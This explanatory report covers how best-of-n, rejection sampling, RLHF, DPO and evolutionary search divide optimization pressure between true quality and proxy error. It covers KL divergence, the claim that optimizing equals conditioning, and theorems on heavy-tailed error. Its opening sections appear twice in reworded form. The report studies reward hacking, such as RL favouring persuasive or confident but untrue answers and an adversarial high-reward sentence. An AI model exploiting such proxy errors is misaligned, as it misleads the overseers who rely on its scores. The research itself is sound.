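# How selection methods divide optimization pressure between true quality and proxy error

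## Proxy scores, true quality and the claim that optimizing is like conditioning

Optimizing a proxy means choosing, or training for, a high value of something measurable because the thing wanted is hard to measure. Schools do this with exam marks. Developers of language models do it on a large scale because they cannot have an expert check every answer for helpfulness or accuracy, so they optimize a score that stands in for the check. Part of the resulting gain in score is real improvement and part is error in the measure. The split depends on how good the measure is and may also depend on the optimization method, though researchers disagree about how much.

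### Score, quality and error

The proxy score, U, is the number available to the selection method. It is meant to measure true quality, V. Proxy error, X, is the difference between them, so U = V + X.

Suppose an essay deserves 60 marks and gets 72. Eight of the extra marks come from neat handwriting, which this examiner always rewards, and four come from the examiner's good mood. The proxy score U is 72, the true quality V is 60 and the error X is 12. If the examiner marks the same essay again next week, the handwriting will again add eight marks, but the examiner's mood might add four, add none or subtract three. The handwriting marks are repeatable error, which recurs every time someone scores the same output, and the mood marks are evaluation noise, which takes a new value each time.

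In a post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI gives the example of wanting to optimize a language model's responses for the question "How helpful is this response?" Careful human checking is expensive, so the company trains a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences, and uses its predictions as the proxy. If the reward model gives extra points for a confident tone, a confident wrong answer gets those points every time. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so nearly all of its error is repeatable. Human raters also add noise, as do software tests that depend on timing or random inputs.

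Noise is easier to reduce than repeatable error, because averaging many scorings shrinks noise but leaves repeatable error unchanged. A commenter on a 2023 forum post about proxy errors suggested limiting extreme errors by averaging enough independent evaluations, but added that real independence is very hard to get because human raters share many biases. Averaging their scores does not remove the biases they all share.

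The equation U = V + X defines X as the difference between the score U and the quality V, so it assumes only that the two are on the same scale. A claim about how X behaves, for instance that it is independent of V, is a further assumption. In experiments, V is usually itself a stand-in for true quality, either a stronger "gold" reward model or a check of correctness.

### Five ways of applying pressure

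Every method below starts from a base distribution, meaning the distribution of outputs before any selection, which is usually that of the starting model.

- Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The model itself stays as it was.
- Rejection sampling fixes a threshold and throws away every output that scores below it. Developers use the survivors directly or train the model on them.
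- Policy-gradient reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights over many rounds so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. With a reward model trained on human judgements as the score, this is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs in which a judge preferred one to the other, and makes the preferred one relatively more likely than it was under the starting model. It needs no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no new samples during training.
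- Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, drops the low scorers, and makes new candidates by altering or combining the rest. After many generations the population can contain things that the starting distribution would almost never have produced.

The names are not entirely settled. OpenAI's post treats "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n, although best-of-n uses a fixed number of draws and rejection sampling uses a fixed threshold.

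Comparing these methods requires some measure of how much pressure each one has applied. The usual choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of the new distribution q from the base distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs y drawn from q.

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the factor by which each output has become more likely. It is measured in nats. When a method keeps only the outputs in some set and leaves their relative odds unchanged, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's base probability. Keeping the best half of outputs gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, and keeping the best hundredth gives 4.6. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, its RL runs typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, which is equivalent to keeping one output in 22,000.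 KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction, so two methods with the same divergence can change the outputs in different ways.

That fall in true quality is a case of Goodhart's law, usually put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say overoptimization occurs when people have optimized a metric so hard that further optimization is useless or harmful. This report uses the term more narrowly, for the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. If quality is still rising, but more slowly than the score, the proxy is inefficient but optimizing it still helps. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the typical case as a training run that looks healthy because reward is still climbing, while evaluations of actual use peak and then decline.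 Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for both RL and best-of-n, using a gold reward model in place of human judges.

### Optimization as conditioning

Conditioning on a fact means restricting attention to the cases where it holds. If we take a million outputs from the base distribution and keep only those that score above 90, the remaining outputs follow the base distribution conditioned on a score above 90. Optimization as conditioning is the claim that optimized outputs have the same distribution as base outputs known to have a high proxy score. If so, optimization doesn't introduce new ways to get a high score without high quality. At a given score, good outputs and outputs that scored well by luck appear in the same proportions as in the base distribution.

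Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas (2023) state the claim most plainly in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, though they did not believe it literally. They modelled optimization as conditioning on a score threshold in order to prove theorems about how extreme errors affect the outcome. For example, they picture an AI that writes alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) as drawing a random 10,000-bit document and conditioning on a high human rating. They list the equation of optimizing with conditioning as one of two "really strong assumptions", the other being that X and V are independent, and say that real life violates both. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights in small steps, has inductive biases, meaning that it tends to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. They also note, citing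 Gao and colleagues, that RL produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n does for a given level of optimization.

The claim is exactly true of resampling, but it is not guaranteed to hold for training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* points out that resampling until some condition B is true yields a property A with exactly the probability of A given B.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea differently, treating a language model as a predictor of the world and a prompt as evidence about which world it is in. Evidence about a later event is also evidence about its causes. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. Similarly, a high rating is evidence of whatever usually causes high ratings, including good work.

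Conditioning is limited to what can be observed, which they illustrate with a camera watching a diamond in a vault. One can condition on the camera showing the diamond but not on the diamond being there, because a thief might have put a screen in front of the lens. Proxy scores have the same limit. Conditioning on a high score returns some candidates that are truly good and others that score well only because of proxy error, and the share of each depends on how common they were to begin with.

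Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning by RL with a KL penalty (a penalty for moving away from the starting model) as another way to extract a conditional, though they are unsure that the predictive picture is the best one for RLHF. Under the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", the model is still a predictor after RLHF, but is now conditioned on something. This hypothesis is mostly about generalization, meaning what the model will do in situations unlike its training, and much less about how much reward it gets or how much true quality rises with that reward. These are separate questions, because a model could act as a conditioned predictor when the condition is something other than "the score is above 90", and it could also match the average quality of high-scoring base outputs without being a predictor.

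### Is training worse than filtering?

The argument over whether RL corrupts a proxy more than filtering does was already under way in December 2022. *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck Shlegeris, 2022) said that RLHF did not seem worse than other ways of getting a model to use its abilities helpfully. David Dalrymple (davidad) replied that human feedback is systematically wrong, for example in preferring an impressive confabulation to "I don't know". He argued that a model trained to predict text keeps some of the correlations in that text between looking well reasoned and being well reasoned, and that RL puts pressure on exactly those correlations and breaks them by favouring outputs that look well reasoned. Filtering finished outputs, he argued, leaves the correlations in place, so the outputs that pass are more likely to have the quality that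 raters thought they were selecting for.

Shlegeris accepted the first two steps and doubted the rest. If RL with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, it yields the base distribution with extra weight on answers the overseer likes, and Shlegeris saw no general reason for this to break correlations more than best-of-n does. However, Shlegeris was not satisfied with a reply that relied on the penalty, and later narrowed it to the claim that RL and conditioning can give different results, but nobody can tell which is worse at a given reward without knowing the joint distribution of score and quality.

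Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, then built a small model in which Dalrymple's claim holds. Each output is a weighted blend of three components. A adds both truth and persuasiveness, B adds only truth, and C only persuasiveness. The weights sum to one, and only persuasiveness is measurable. Filtering for persuasive outputs also raises truth, because some of the persuasiveness comes from A. RL can change the weights, and if C is on average more persuasive than A, it puts all the weight on C.

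For example, if the components have equal weights, spreads of 1, and averages of 1, 1 and 1.2, RL produces outputs with an average persuasiveness of 1.2 and no truth. Base outputs with a persuasiveness of 1.2 have an average truth of 0.9.

Paul Christiano objected that this model cannot represent the distribution that conditioning would produce. It can only shift weight among fixed components, which forces truth and persuasion to compete. Christiano argued that with a KL penalty, such a capability limit is the only possible source of a mismatch between optimizing and conditioning. Without the penalty, whether they match depends on the details of gradient descent, though Christiano said the two looked quite similar in practice. Marks also gave the example little weight, partly because it shows no overoptimization under best-of-n, even though overoptimization does occur with that method. Marks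 still used it to illustrate that RL strengthens whatever causes high scores, while filtering responds only to what is correlated with them.

Erik Jenner gave an even simpler example. Suppose score and quality are normally distributed and positively correlated. If you draw a thousand outputs and take the one with the highest score, its quality will probably be high too. With a correlation of 0.5, a score about 3.1 standard deviations above average corresponds to an expected quality about 1.5 standard deviations above average. If you instead change the distribution so that a typical output scores that high, and the change moves only the average score, quality does not improve. Jenner was openly unsure which kind of change RLHF makes in a real network, and I think the whole exchange depends on that question.

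## Proxy scores, true quality and the claim that optimizing is like conditioning

Optimizing a proxy means choosing, or training for, a high value of something measurable because what we want is hard to measure. Schools do this with exam marks, and developers of language models do it on a large scale. Developers cannot have an expert check every answer for helpfulness or accuracy, so they optimize a score that stands in for the check. Part of the resulting gain in score is real improvement and part is error in the measure. The split depends on how good the measure is and may also depend on the optimization method, though researchers disagree about how much.

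### Score, quality and error

A selection method has access only to the proxy score, U. People want this score to measure true quality, V. The proxy error, X, is the difference between them, so U = V + X.

Suppose an essay deserves 60 marks and gets 72, so V is 60, U is 72 and X is 12. Eight of the extra marks come from neat handwriting, which this examiner always rewards, and four come from the examiner's good mood that afternoon. If the examiner marks the same essay again next week, the handwriting will earn the same eight marks, but the examiner's mood may add four marks, add none or take away three. The handwriting marks are repeatable error, which recurs every time someone scores the same output, while the mood marks are evaluation noise, which varies from one scoring to the next.

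An OpenAI post on Goodhart's law gives a language-model example in which the goal is to optimize the answer to "How helpful is this response?" Careful human checking is expensive, so the company trains a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences, and uses its predictions as the proxy. If the reward model gives extra points for a confident tone, a confident wrong answer gets those points every time. A reward model normally returns the same number for the same text, so nearly all of its error is repeatable. Scores from human raters, and from software tests that depend on timing or random inputs, contain noise as well as repeatable error.

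Noise is easier to reduce than repeatable error because averaging many scorings shrinks noise but leaves repeatable error, including any bias the raters share. A commenter on Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas's *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), a forum post about proxy errors, suggested limiting extreme errors by averaging enough independent evaluations, but added that real independence is very hard to get because different people's ratings are correlated.

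The equation U = V + X defines X as the difference between the proxy score U and true quality V, which requires no assumption except that the two are on the same scale. Claims about how X behaves, such as that it is independent of V, do require further assumptions. In experiments, V is usually itself a stand-in for true quality, either a stronger "gold" reward model or a check of correctness.

### Five ways of applying pressure

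Every method below starts from a base distribution, meaning the distribution of outputs before any selection, which is usually that of the starting model.

- Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The model itself stays as it was.
- Rejection sampling fixes a threshold and throws away every output that scores below it. Developers use the survivors directly or train the model on them.
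- Policy-gradient reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights over many rounds so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. With a reward model trained on human judgements as the score, this is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs in which a judge preferred one to the other, and shifts the odds towards the preferred one, with the starting model as the reference point. It needs no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no new samples during training.
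- Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, drops the low scorers, and makes new candidates by altering or combining the rest. After many generations the population can contain things that the starting distribution would almost never have produced.

The names are not entirely settled. OpenAI's post, for example, uses "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n, although keeping the best of a fixed number of samples is a different rule from accepting any sample that scores above a fixed threshold.

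Comparing these methods requires some measure of how much pressure each one has applied. The usual choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of the new distribution q from the base distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs y drawn from q.

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the factor by which each output has become more likely. It is measured in nats. When a method keeps only the outputs in some set, without changing their relative odds, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the base distribution. Keeping the best half of outputs gives 0.69 nats, and keeping the best hundredth gives 4.6. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, its RL runs typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, which is equivalent to keeping one output in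 22,000. KL divergence measures how much the distribution changes but not in which direction, so two methods with the same KL divergence can change the outputs in different ways.

That fall in true quality is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use "overoptimization" for cases where people have optimized a metric so hard that further optimization is useless or harmful. A narrower definition is more convenient for comparing methods. It limits overoptimization to the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. If quality is still rising, but more slowly than the score, the proxy is inefficient but still worth optimizing. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the typical case as a training run that looks healthy, with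 reward still climbing, while downstream evaluations peak and then decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for both RL and best-of-n, using a gold reward model in place of human judges.

### Optimization as conditioning

Conditioning on a fact means restricting attention to the cases where it holds. For example, if we draw a million outputs from the base distribution and keep those that score above 90, we have a sample from the base distribution conditioned on a score above 90. Optimization as conditioning is the claim that optimized outputs have the same distribution as base outputs known to have a high proxy score. If so, good outputs and lucky ones appear in the same proportions as they do among base outputs with that score, and optimization adds no new way to score well without being good.

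Kwa and Thomas state the claim most plainly, though they did not believe it literally. They modelled optimization as conditioning on a score threshold in order to prove theorems about how extreme errors affect the outcome. In one illustration, they treat an AI that writes alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) as drawing a random document of 10,000 bits, conditional on a high human rating. They list two "really strong assumptions", that optimizing is equivalent to conditioning and that X (the error) and V (the true quality) are independent, and say that real life violates both. They note that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights in small steps, has inductive biases, or tendencies to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. They also cite Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement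 learning (RL) moves much further from the initial model in KL divergence than best-of-n does for a given level of optimization.

At least one method, resampling until some condition B is true, is exactly equivalent to conditioning. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* points out that the result then has a property A with exactly the probability of A given B. Training is not guaranteed to produce that probability.

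*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to language models, treating the model as a predictor of the world and a prompt as evidence about which world it is in. Evidence about a later event is also evidence about its causes. For example, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. By the same logic, a high rating is evidence of whatever usually causes high ratings, and good work is one such cause.

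One can condition only on what is observed, which they illustrate with a diamond in a vault under a camera. One can condition on the camera showing the diamond but not on the diamond being there, because a thief might have put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, conditioning on a high proxy score selects some candidates with high true quality and others whose scores are inflated by error. The share of each depends on how common they were before conditioning.

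Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning by RL with a KL penalty (a charge for moving away from the starting model) as another way to extract a conditional, though they are unsure that the predictive picture is the best one for RLHF. The "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that the model is still a predictor after RLHF, now conditioned on something. This is mostly a hypothesis about how the model will generalize to situations unlike its training, and much less about how much reward it collects. The hypothesis and the claim about scores can each be true without the other. A model could act as a conditioned predictor when the condition is something other than "the score is above 90". It could also match the average quality of high-scoring base outputs without being a predictor.

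### Is training worse than filtering?

By December 2022, people were already arguing about whether RL corrupts a proxy more than filtering does. Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, wrote that RLHF did not seem worse than the other ways of getting a model to use its abilities helpfully. David Dalrymple (davidad) replied that human feedback is systematically wrong, for example in preferring an impressive confabulation to "I don't know". He argued that a model trained to predict text keeps some of the correlations in that text between looking well reasoned and being coherent, and that RL puts pressure on exactly those correlations and breaks them in favour of looking well reasoned. Filtering finished outputs leaves the correlations in place, he argued, so outputs that pass are more likely to have the quality that the raters thought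 they were selecting for.

Shlegeris accepted the first two steps and doubted the rest. If RL with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, it yields the base distribution with extra weight on answers the overseer likes, and Shlegeris saw no general reason for this to break correlations more than best-of-n does. However, Shlegeris was not satisfied with a reply that relied on the penalty, and later made a narrower claim that RL and conditioning may not give the same result, but nobody can tell which is worse at a given reward without further assumptions about how score and quality are related.

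Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, then built a small model in which Dalrymple is right. Each output is a weighted blend of three components. A adds both truth and persuasiveness, B adds only truth, and C adds only persuasiveness. The weights sum to one, and only persuasiveness can be measured. Filtering for persuasive outputs also raises truth, because some of the persuasiveness comes from A. RL can change the weights, and if C is more persuasive than A on average, RL puts all the weight on C.

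For example, if the components have equal weights, spreads of 1, and averages of 1, 1 and 1.2, RL produces outputs with an average persuasiveness of 1.2 and no truth. Base outputs with a persuasiveness of 1.2 have an average truth of 0.9.

Paul Christiano objected that this model cannot represent the distribution that conditioning would produce. It can only shift weight among fixed components, so truth and persuasion compete by construction. Christiano argued that with a KL penalty, only such a capability limit could cause a mismatch between RL and conditioning, whereas without the penalty the result depends on the details of gradient descent, though the two looked quite similar in practice. Marks also gave the example little weight, partly because it shows no overoptimization under best-of-n, even though overoptimization does occur there. Marks still took from it that RL strengthens whatever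 causes high scores, while filtering responds only to what is correlated with them.

Erik Jenner simplified this further. Suppose score and quality are normally distributed and positively correlated. If we draw a thousand outputs and take the one with the highest score, its quality will probably be high too. With a correlation of 0.5, an output scoring 3.1 standard deviations above average has an expected quality about 1.5 standard deviations above average. If we instead change the distribution so that a typical output scores that high, and the change moves only the average score, quality does not improve. Jenner said he was unsure which kind of change RLHF makes in a real network, and most of the disagreement depends on that.

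Nobody in the exchange showed that filtering is safe. Jenner suspected that it looks safer only because people never filter hard enough to match the scores of a trained model. Rohin Shah expected conditioning to suffer more from what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, where the link between score and quality fails at extreme scores, because a filter can reach high scores only by taking increasingly strange outputs. Lawrence Chan gave an example that favors conditioning. In it, a million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. Conditioning on a reward above 99 picks the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 draws. With RL, it is very hard to set a KL penalty that lets the model learn anything from the reward without endlessly repeating the adversarial sentence.

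Kwa and Thomas's post advised anyone relying on an AI to generate plans and an evaluator to rate them to have one of three things: an evaluator without extreme errors, an argument that dependence between error and quality helps, or a reason why training on feedback would differ in important ways from conditioning on high feedback scores. In May 2023, a commenter objected that the last item privileged the hypothesis that training and conditioning are the same, when generally they are not. The commenter asked why, if SGD has as many inductive biases as the post admits, the burden should fall on those who expect a difference. The reply was that inductive biases would not help unless someone engineered them to favour V over X, when the training signal contains only the sum. The reply also cited Gao and colleagues, who had found a similar relation between proxy and gold scores under RL and best-of-n,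 and it concluded that the null hypothesis should be that training does about as well as conditioning.

That seems fair as a starting guess, but "about as well" is a weaker claim than the one in the theorems. It concerns average quality at a given score, and two methods can have the same average while producing quite different outputs. The evidence also came from one family of experiments.

Another commenter under the post described one way the guess could fail. If people rate alignment research lower because a machine wrote it, a machine that gets high ratings anyway must have made up for the penalty somehow. Its papers will therefore differ from the usual highly rated ones, and the old relation between rating and quality may not hold for them.

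Suppose experts grade a sample of base outputs and plot average true quality against proxy score. The result is the calibration curve, E[V | U = u]. If optimizing is like conditioning, this one curve predicts the result of every method. For example, if base outputs that score 90 have an average quality of 70, then outputs that reach 90 through filtering, training or evolutionary search will also average 70. If the claim fails for some method, the curve can be accurate for best-of-n but greatly overestimate the quality of a trained model with the same score, and developers will have to pay for new expert judgements each time they change the method.

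## What conditioning predicts, and how to test a method against it

The calibration curve predicts the quality of optimized outputs if the method changes each output's probability only according to its proxy score. Such a change is a score-only reweighting. In symbols, the new distribution is

q(y) = p(y) · w(U(y)),

where p(y) is the base probability of output y and w(U(y)) is a factor that depends on its score. Suppose two essays both score 72 and one is three times as likely as the other. The reweighting multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at three to one. The mix of outputs at each score therefore stays as it was, and so does their average quality. Only the share of outputs at each score changes. It follows that

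E_q[V] = the average of E[V | U = u] over scores u drawn from the optimized outputs.

For example, suppose a proxy gives scores of 1, 2 or 3, and experts find that base outputs with these scores have an average quality of 40, 60 and 70. If half of the base outputs score 1, 30% score 2 and 20% score 3, their average quality is 52. After optimization, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. The outputs of a score-only method would then have an average quality of 0.1 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 64. If experts grade the optimized outputs and the average is 55, the method has also changed which outputs appear at a given score, and the new ones are worse on average.

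The evidence against conditioning is a gap in true quality between optimized outputs and base outputs with the same score. A fall in true quality alone is not enough, because the calibration curve may itself turn down at high scores, and then a pure filter will overoptimize too. If the scores contain evaluation noise, the comparison must use the scores that the method acted on, because rescoring the winners will usually give lower ones.

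Another check needs no experts. KL divergence splits into two parts:

KL(q‖p) = the KL between the two distributions of scores + the average KL among outputs with the same score.

Under score-only reweighting, none of the KL divergence comes from changes among outputs with the same score. In the example above, changing the score distribution takes 0.5 nats. If the optimized model is 5 nats from the base model, the other 4.5 come from changes among outputs with equal scores. These changes may be harmless, such as a preference for certain synonyms. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change in ways that add KL without raising the proxy or gold score. A large remainder therefore rules out score-only reweighting but doesn't show whether quality suffered.

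### Three questions for each method

To test a method against the formula, we need to establish whether an output's gain depends only on its score, what shape the weight w has, and whether the base distribution p stays fixed while the method runs.

Filtering meets the score-only condition by construction, but training may not. A gradient step that makes one high-scoring answer more likely also shifts the probability of answers that the network represents similarly, whatever their scores. The probabilities of two answers that both score 90 can therefore increase by different factors, perhaps because one shares its phrasing with many other high-scoring answers.

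The weight can be a threshold, which is zero below some score and constant above it. In best-of-n, the weight depends on an output's rank, meaning the share of base outputs that score lower. The exponential tilt multiplies each probability by exp(U/β) and then rescales the total to one. The weight's shape affects average quality when the calibration curve bends. In the example, if every output scores 2, the average quality is 60. If half score 1 and half score 3, the average score is still 2 but the average quality is 55. With a straight calibration curve, the average score alone would determine the average quality.

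The shape of the rule also determines how much influence a single outlier score has. In Chan's example of the adversarial sentence, a rank rule would give that sentence nearly the same weight as the runner-up, while an exponential rule would give it nearly all the weight unless β is extremely large.

Repeated reweighting alone does not invalidate a prediction made from the base distribution. If a method reweights by the same score five times, the result is the base distribution multiplied by five functions of the score, and their product is also a function of the score. The prediction can fail when new outputs enter between rounds, such as mutated candidates or the outputs of a network that has generalized from the candidates selected in the last round. In RL, as Gao and colleagues note, each step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

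A calibration curve is specific to one base distribution and can look quite different for another. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that one reward model's top-scoring programs were correct more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but less often than average when Claude 3 Haiku did.

### How Gaussian error divides the gain

The simplest calibration curve comes from quality and error that are independent and normally distributed (Gaussian). Measure both from their averages, so that an average output has V = 0 and X = 0. The probability density of a combination of quality v and error x is then proportional to

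exp(−v²/(2 Var(V)) − x²/(2 Var(X))).

Among all combinations that add up to a score of u, the most probable one has v and x in the ratio of their variances. For Gaussian variables the most probable value is also the average, so

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If both variances are 1, a score of 4 means an expected quality of 2 and an expected error of 2. If Var(X) is 3 instead, the expected quality is 1. Gao and colleagues derive the same split and show that it also holds approximately when quality is Gaussian and the error is bounded and small.

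This curve is a straight line that slopes upwards, so independent Gaussian error makes the proxy overstate the gain but never makes true quality fall. Gold scores did eventually fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they infer that the error there can't have been only independent Gaussian noise. They think the scores fell mainly because optimization produced outputs outside the range the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

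Correlation between quality and error changes the slope. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, give it as (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of quality, b the variance of error and c their covariance. The slope is always positive in the case they study, where quality varies more than error, but it can be negative when error varies more. With a = 1, b = 3 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.5, so each extra point of score comes with half a point less quality. This could happen if padding inflates the reward model's scores and weak answers contain the most padding.

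Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that, in their Gaussian case, the correlation between score and quality among the selected outputs shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, even though average quality keeps growing. They call this "benign" Goodhart. With independent error and both variances equal to 1, the correlation is 0.71 among all outputs and about 0.27 among those scoring above 4, but the latter have an average quality of 2.2. So if scores barely predict quality among the top outputs, a developer can't conclude that selecting them was useless.

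### One extreme cause or two moderate ones

Gaussian error does less harm to selection because its extreme values are rare. A quantity is heavy-tailed if it produces extreme values more often than any exponential decay allows, and light-tailed otherwise. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* illustrates the difference by showing how quality and error can add up to a high score.

If quality and error are both standard normal, a total of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to consist of 3 and 3 than of 6 and 0. Each extra unit of either one lowers its density by a larger factor than the last, so a high total most likely combines some of each. If both instead have heavy tails, with densities that fall off like exp(−√|x|), a total of 100 is about 63 times more likely to consist of 100 and 0 than of 50 and 50. High scores then come almost entirely from one of the two, and nearly always from error if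 error has the heavier tail. For densities that fall off like exp(−|x|^c), a high total most likely combines moderate amounts of both when c is above 1 and comes mostly from one extreme value when c is below 1.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved results about how E[V | X + V ≥ t] changes as the selection threshold t rises, assuming V and X are independent.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It has three conditions:

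- Quality has a finite average.
- Error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors exceeds a very large value about twice as often as a single error does, because one of the two is almost always responsible on its own.
- The tail of quality is lighter than the tail of error by more than a factor of t.

Expected quality then returns to E[V], the base average. All of the selection pressure ends up in the error.

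For example, suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. To pass a threshold of 10, an output with V = 0 needs an error above 10, and an output with V = 2 needs one above 8, which is 1.95 times as likely. At a threshold of 100, the better output is only 1.06 times as likely to pass, and at 1,000 it is only 1.006 times as likely, so the filter barely separates the two.

The proof divides the outputs that pass into four groups by quality and shows that nearly all of them are of ordinary quality. Outputs of ordinary quality pass in nearly their original proportions, for the reason just given. Very bad outputs are already rare and need an even larger error to pass. Outputs whose quality and error are both moderately large are rare because one extreme value is more likely than two moderate ones. Outputs that pass on quality alone are rare because quality has a lighter tail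 than error.

Theorem 6 covers errors with a tail so light that Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for a Gaussian. If quality has a finite average and no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises. For any quality level c, an output below c needs an error at least one unit larger to pass the threshold than an output above c + 1 does. As the threshold rises, the larger error becomes arbitrarily unlikely relative to the smaller one, so the share of selected outputs below c goes to zero, however high c is. With standard normal error, an output with V = 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass a threshold of 10 as an output with V = 0.

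*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure.

A commenter on the original post objected to calling a return to the base average "catastrophic", since it only puts us back where we started. The reply was that the name alludes to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses an old one, and that it is bad enough if alignment training leaves a model no better aligned than before.

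If quality and error are independent, selecting items whose score exceeds a threshold can't push average quality below the base average. For any given error x, an item passes the threshold t only if its quality V exceeds t − x, and this requirement can't lower average quality. The same is true of any weight that depends only on the score and never decreases as the score rises, because such a weight is a mixture of thresholds. So if a method that uses such weights produces average quality below the base average, quality and error can't be independent.

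### When quality has a ceiling

In many tasks, quality has an upper limit. For example, a program is either correct or not. Gui and colleagues work out what happens at extreme scores in such cases, again assuming independent error.

Their analysis uses the rate at which the error's log density falls, ψ(x) = −d/dx ln(density of X at x). Suppose an output has a very high score s. Perhaps it has quality v and error s − v, or perhaps it is one unit better and has an error one unit smaller. The smaller error is more probable by a factor of about exp(ψ(s)). If ψ approaches a limit λ, then quality among the highest scorers follows the base distribution of quality multiplied by exp(λV) and rescaled. The result depends on λ:

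- With Gaussian error, ψ grows without limit. Only the highest quality remains a plausible explanation of the score, and the calibration curve rises to the maximum.
- With Laplace error, whose density falls by the same factor with every unit, ψ is constant at 1/b, where b is the scale of the error. The curve levels off at a plateau between the base average and the maximum.
- With Student-t error, whose tails follow a power law, ψ shrinks towards zero. The curve returns to the base average.

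For example, suppose half of the base outputs are correct (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0). Suppose also that the error has a scale of 1 and that the Student-t distribution has three degrees of freedom. Bayes' rule then gives the share of correct outputs at each score.

| Proxy score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
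| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

The three proxies are almost equally useful at a score of 2, but at a score of 100 one is nearly perfect and another is barely better than chance.

Gui and colleagues also prove exactly which independent errors can make the curve fall. If ψ never decreases, as with Gaussian and Laplace error, the curve never falls, whatever the distribution of quality. The curve can fall if ψ decreases anywhere, and it then does so somewhere for at least one task with only two quality levels. Student-t error can therefore make the curve fall, because beyond a certain size, each further unit of error lowers the probability density by a smaller proportion than the one before.

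Even a tiny share of heavy-tailed error eventually brings the curve back to the base average. Suppose a reward model has Gaussian error except on one output in a million, where the error is heavy-tailed. Those rare outputs will make up nearly all of the most extreme scores, but experts who grade a thousand base outputs have only about a 0.1% chance of seeing even one. This seriously limits the test, because a measured calibration curve is reliable only up to the highest scores with plenty of graded base outputs, and a trained model may typically score higher than that.

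### When bad outputs have the widest errors

So far the error has had the same spread for good and bad outputs, although its average shifted with quality in the correlated Gaussian case. If the spread is widest for bad outputs, selection can do worse than random choice even when the error is Gaussian.

Suppose half the outputs are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0), and the error is Gaussian with mean zero in both groups but has a standard deviation of 1 for good outputs and 2 for bad ones. The share of good outputs is 69% at a score of 1, 67% at 2, 45% at 3, 14% at 4 and 1.5% at 5, compared with 50% when picking at random. Bad outputs dominate the highest scores because their errors vary more, even though the proxy isn't biased in their favour. A score of 5 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for bad outputs and 4 above the mean for good ones.

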